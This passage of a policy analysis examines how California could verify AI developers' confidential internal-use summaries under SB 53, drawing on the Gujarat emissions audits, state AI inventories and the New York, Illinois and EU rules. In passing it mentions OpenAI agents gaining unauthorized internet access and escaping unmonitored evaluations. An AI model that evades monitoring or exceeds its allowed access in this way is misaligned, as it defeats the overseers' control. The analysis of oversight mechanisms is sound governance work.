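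The usual Gujarat reports contained the kind of detail that many AI frameworks lack, yet almost three in ten readings falsely showed compliance. If California made companies give figures, some might be false too, but the requirement would still help an insider. An employee who knew that an auditor had never taken a sample could contradict a specific pollution reading, but could do little with a statement that the plant "manages emissions responsibly".

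An internal-use summary would be harder to recheck. An engineering college can return to the same chimney a week or two later and expect roughly similar emissions, but nobody can observe in April whether a company's monitoring was on in March. An inspector would have to rely on the company's logs, which SB 53 does not generally require it to keep. The Gujarat regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity, and about 10 percent of the plants in the study had lost a utility connection in the previous year. Honest reports there had consequences that Cal OES cannot impose. The summaries also have no outside auditor whose incentives the state could change.

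### California's inventory of high-risk AI

California has had a similar problem with reports from its own agencies. A 2023 law requires the state's Department of Technology to compile an annual inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems. These systems assist or replace human decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as those on someone's education, job, health care or treatment in the criminal justice system.

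For its first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, the California Department of Technology emailed 204 agencies instructions to list their own systems. The department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) recorded replies from 198 agencies and no high-risk systems. The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters (2025) that the department didn't know which algorithms agencies were using and had reported only what they told it.

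In June 2026, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* listed six such systems in use. Three belonged to the prison system, including COMPAS, which helps staff plan prisoners' rehabilitation. California State University used one system to detect cheating in remote exams and another to detect AI-written essays. The state's employment department used the sixth to look for fraud in unemployment claims.

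California's corrections department had been using COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The corrections and employment departments had both replied to the first survey, and the same definition of a high-risk system appears in both inventories. The corrections department had therefore left out an existing system, either by mistake or because it read the definition differently.

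KPBS reported that the technology department attributed the longer list to more thorough checking, including meetings with agencies. That can't be the whole explanation, because the department said its staff met with agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Those meetings could confirm or remove an entry, but were less likely to uncover a system at an agency that had listed none. Press coverage of the first inventory may also have made agencies more careful. Copeland and Glaberson (2026) argued in *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* that the law had been destined to fail.

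The checking also led six other agencies to withdraw a total of seven systems they had initially reported, after they decided that the systems did not meet the definition. The technology department agreed. An AI company could have an equally sound reason for leaving a worrying test out of its summary.

The comparison with SB 53 has limits. State agencies don't compete for customers, and they had less reason than an AI company to fear a fine. The first inventory was also public, so journalists could identify well-known systems missing from it without an insider's help, which nobody outside the government could do with a summary sent to Cal OES.

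But the inventory had one advantage over the summaries. The department had asked every agency the same direct question, so anyone who knew about COMPAS could see that the answer was wrong. SB 53 does not require a company with nothing to report to say so, so an insider may have no statement to contradict.

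## Rules and proposals that would make the summaries easier to check

Companies filing under SB 53 have no set question to answer, unlike the agencies in California's AI inventory. New York and Illinois have since copied the summary requirement without adding a set question, although both changed other details in ways that would help an insider's report count.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

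New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's duty almost word for word and doesn't specify what a summary must contain. But a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries, and a company will need that office's agreement to file on any schedule other than every three months. A missing summary will therefore be easier to recognize as a breach than it is in California.

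The New York office must also consider sending summaries to the state's Attorney General, and it may send them to "other governmental entities", which could arguably include officials in California. Most usefully, it can adopt rules that add reporting requirements, so it could prescribe what a summary must contain without new legislation. But the New York act has no whistleblower section, so insiders there will have to rely on other laws.

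Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar law on July 7, 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that it includes the internal-use summaries. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law takes effect in January 2027, but some obligations, including the audit, begin in January 2028.

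The Senate-passed version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the duty to submit summaries, the ban on false statements and the audit requirement in one section. Because the auditor must check compliance with that whole section, the audit should cover whether the company's summaries were complete and true. The bill also protects covered employees who report to the state emergency agency that receives the summaries, while SB 53 does not name Cal OES as a recipient of protected reports.

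The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each of its most capable models when it puts the model on the EU market. The report describes the company's risk assessment, its safeguards and how it uses the model, including to develop other models. The company may not have to report on a model it only uses internally.

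Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand further documents and fine companies for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The word "incomplete" could cover some omissions that SB 53's false-statement rule does not.

| Rule | Is internal use covered? | What must a report contain? | Who may demand the full assessment? | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
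| SB 53 (in force) | Yes | A summary, with no listed contents | The Attorney General, under general subpoena powers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | A summary, plus anything the state adds by rule | The act gives nobody this power expressly | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois's law (from January 2027) | Yes | A summary, with no listed contents | The outside auditor, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
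| EU code and AI Act (in force) | Partly | Risk assessment, safeguards and uses of the model | The European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois both copied California's good-faith exception. Their higher penalties for repeat violations could matter because companies file the summaries every quarter. If a court treated four false summaries as four violations, the maximum total penalty would be $4 million in California and $10 million in each of the other two states.

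### What California has signed and what it is considering

California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed two laws on checking AI companies' claims. According to the governor, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813 establishes a framework for "independent verification organizations" that can assess AI systems for safety.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in July, before final passage. The bill would create a state commission by July 2027 to write two kinds of standard. Auditors would use the minimum standard to check whether a company complied with California law, and the advanced standard to check whether it did substantially more. The commission could presumably write a minimum standard for SB 53, including the summaries. The bill would give California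 a way to approve auditors, but it would not require AI developers to hire one or make companies liable merely for failing to meet a standard. One of its supporters described the system as voluntary.

The Government Operations Agency's November 2026 report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, goes further, but it contains recommendations rather than law. The agency recommends that:

- the state set baseline standards for all AI companies;
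- companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies report more kinds of safety incident;
- the state have power to order an emergency shutdown and to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

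Wider incident reporting would give the state something to compare the summaries with, although none of these recommendations is specifically about the summaries. If OpenAI had been required to report its agents' first unauthorized internet access in May, Cal OES could have checked the company's next summary against that report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, hacked companies and government evaluators. GovAI also wants independent investigations. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack, but the EU does not require an independent investigation.

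In the Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly want California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to build up the field of people who can test companies' claims. They treat SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws, but summaries that nobody can check would provide little such evidence.

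In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of new models during training and evaluation. Unlike a better summary, a monitoring requirement would let an engineer establish a violation by proving that monitoring was off, whatever the company later wrote in its summary.

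OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. That is a reason to look closely at who would have to comply. But the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack were unmonitored, and a monitoring rule would have addressed that.

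### Asking direct questions

The simplest way to make the summaries checkable would be for California to ask for particular facts. No California official or lawmaker appears to have proposed a form for the summaries, though some of these questions resemble the disclosures that Charnock and colleagues suggest. For the period since the last filing, a form could ask:

- which models the company used internally, including unreleased ones, and for what;
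- which internal systems ran AI agents without monitoring, and what the company counts as monitoring;
- when monitoring failed, and for how long;
- which assessments of catastrophic risk the company made, when, and with what conclusions;
- whether anyone who worked on an assessment recorded disagreement with its conclusion.

A company whose monitoring was off for three weeks in March would then have to report the outage, deny it or leave the answer blank. The engineer's evidence would contradict a denial. Cal OES could ask about a blank, which might amount to a denial in context. The last question would also help check an insider's allegation that management overruled the safety team, which few summaries would otherwise address.

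The form's questions would need careful wording. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have accurately and reassuringly answered "What share of coding-agent sessions do you monitor?", because the agents that escaped were running on a different system. Asking which systems were not monitored would have been much more useful. Even then, the form would do little to expose an executive's secret project unless it also asked which accounts were exempt from monitoring.

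Fixed questions also go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. New York's approach seems sensible because an agency can revise a form by rule much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Cal OES could add questions to its portal now, but SB 53 probably does not let it require answers.

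Companies might treat the form as a formality and give only the required answers, so it should keep a space for each company to explain its risks in its own words. The Gujarat experiment also showed that people can put false figures in a standardized report. The answers would be much more useful if somebody occasionally checked them.

The most serious drawback is the security risk. A collection of forms from every large developer, listing the systems that nobody is watching, would be very valuable to a hacker. The state could reduce the risk by asking companies to describe only the gaps they had already closed and to report only the number still open, which an insider could still contradict.

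Business groups would probably also object to duplication. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because companies might face conflicting standards in different states. From January, the same developers will owe summaries to California, New York and Illinois. A shared form would cost them less than three separate ones and make it harder for them to tell one state less than another.

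### A named officer's signature

California could require a senior officer to sign each summary. Chief executives and finance chiefs of US public companies already certify their financial reports, but SB 53 has no similar requirement, and the New York and Illinois laws don't appear to have one either. New York requires each company to name a contact for official inquiries, and the Illinois Senate's version requires the lead auditor to sign the audit, but neither person vouches for the summary on the company's behalf. The proposal to have an officer sign the summaries is an inference from financial reporting practice.

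An officer's signature on the summary would help most with the good-faith exception. The officer could certify that they had asked the people who run the monitoring system whether it had failed, and had reviewed the outage records. If the engineer who ran the system said that nobody had asked, the state could test the certification as well as the summary, and that would be much simpler than testing a judgment about catastrophic risk. The company would also find it harder to argue that the summary's author knew nothing about the failure and that the people who knew had no part in writing it.

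The officer could also certify that the summary covers every assessment the company made, or that there were none. SB 53 does not require a company to file a statement when it has no assessments to report, so an insider with a copy of an unreported assessment might have no filing to compare it with. With the certification, the insider could use the copy to contradict a signed statement.

Signing a summary takes almost no effort, but the caution it causes could be expensive. An officer who is personally answerable for a document will want lawyers to review it and subordinates to sign for their own parts. The lawyers will probably add phrases such as "to the best of my knowledge". A signature would add very little to a vague summary, because the officer could truthfully certify a claim as general as "the company maintains robust safeguards". It would be much more useful on a summary that answers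 direct questions.

### Keeping the records

The Legislature considered a retention rule in 2025 and dropped it when the reports became confidential. Restoring it would let the state compare a summary with the assessment behind it when an insider came forward. If the two conflicted, the records could support an allegation that otherwise rested on one person's recollection. If the company had deleted the records, the state could prove that violation without establishing what they contained.

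Neither New York nor Illinois solves this problem. Both repeat California's five-year rule for material that a company redacts from published documents. The Illinois Senate's version also requires companies to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. That preserves the auditor's conclusions but not necessarily the logs.

Complete records of what AI agents did are much harder to store than assessments. Anthropic alone had hundreds of millions of transcripts to search for cybersecurity incidents, and an archive of that size could expose private data or security weaknesses. A reasonable compromise would be to keep assessments, outage records and changes to monitoring settings for five years, and full transcripts for a shorter time unless an investigation had begun.

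Including drafts in the rule would be more controversial. A draft might show that a manager changed "high" to "low", but staff may stop writing frankly if they know an investigator could read their drafts. Requiring companies to keep only the final version and the one the assessment team submitted to management would preserve the most important change without keeping every passing remark.

### Letting the Attorney General see the summaries

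SB 53 leaves it unclear how a summary gets from Cal OES to the Attorney General. One sentence giving the Attorney General access on request would fix this. New York has a weaker version of this idea, a duty to consider sending summaries. The Illinois Senate's version requires both the Attorney General and the emergency agency to protect the reports, which implies that both will have access. No one appears to have proposed an equivalent amendment in California.

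With this change, a state lawyer who received the engineer's report on Monday could compare it with the April summary that week, without asking the company for it and alerting the company to the investigation. The lawyer might quickly find that the summary didn't cover monitoring, which would save both sides a long dispute.

Giving the Attorney General copies of the summaries would cost the state very little, though the summaries could then leak from a second office. Companies might also write more defensively for a reader who can sue them. But the Attorney General can probably obtain the summaries already, by subpoena if necessary, so a careful company's lawyers should now be assuming that office might read them.

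Reviewers with access would still need technical knowledge. A lawyer may not know whether a gap in monitoring mattered, and Cal OES is an emergency agency with little history of overseeing AI companies. It is starting to hire people who know the field, including Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report. Standard questions would also help, since noticing that two answers differ takes less expertise than judging a company's safety argument.

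### Outside verification

Independent checking has the most support of the five changes. It appears in Illinois's law, California's November recommendations, and the June 2026 discussion draft of a federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, described in the committee's analysis of SB 813. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification and controls on internal deployment among the gaps in regulation. ARI warned that without outside verification, California might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

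OpenAI and Anthropic have also endorsed versions of independent assessment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to support it. In June, Anthropic proposed that evaluators should see a company's unredacted risk report, question the company about it and publish any disagreement with the report's main claims. They would also say whether the redactions were appropriate.

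An auditor could compare a summary with the logs before any insider complained. If the engineer later came forward, the audit would show whether anyone had examined monitoring in March, and if it had confirmed an outage, proof of the outage would no longer depend on the engineer's word. Under the federal draft, auditors would also have access to a company's staff. An engineer who would never call the Attorney General might still answer truthfully if an auditor asked whether the monitoring had failed.

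The Illinois audit has some weaknesses as evidence. Under the Senate's version, a company may stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, which could make the auditor a poor witness two years later. The state receives a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that companies have discretion over the redactions. An annual audit might also come many months after a false summary.

The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's usual system. Illinois tries to limit the pressure this puts on auditors by banning financial ties between the two sides and payments that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor may still want the company's business next year. Anthropic has suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators. If there were enough qualified auditors, California could go further and assign them at random, as the researchers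 did in Gujarat.

The AI auditing field may not yet be ready to check the summaries. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis quotes a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards and resources. The Chamber also doubted that SB 813's seven-member commission could have enough expertise to write standards for every use of AI. These are good reasons to start small. A yearly check of a few randomly chosen statements from the summaries of perhaps five companies would need far fewer auditors than a review of every AI system in the state.

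### If companies respond by assessing less

A company must file a summary only if it has assessed catastrophic risk, so any change that makes summaries riskier to file also gives companies a reason to do fewer assessments. A company might call its next study a "capability evaluation", or ask staff to discuss a worrying result in a meeting instead of writing it down. The state would then receive more precise summaries that cover fewer assessments, and an insider's allegation might concern a danger that the company had deliberately avoided assessing.

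Companies have other reasons to keep assessing their models, but these are weakest for a model that stays inside the company. Their frameworks usually commit them to assessments, and they need some for the transparency reports they publish with new models. The baseline standards proposed in November could make up for this if they required an assessment before a company gave a new model broad access to its internal systems, and again after major changes. Companies would have to spend time and computing power on these assessments, and the state would have to decide which changes were major.

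California could also make it less risky for companies to admit errors in their summaries. In 2025 the business coalition asked for time to correct violations, but the Legislature refused. A narrower protection might cover a company that corrects a summary before it learns of an insider's report or a state inquiry, provided the original error was not deliberate. Anthropic's mistaken count of its cybersecurity incidents is the kind of error such a rule should encourage companies to report. The rule would not protect a company that knew monitoring had failed and waited to see whether the engineer would come forward.
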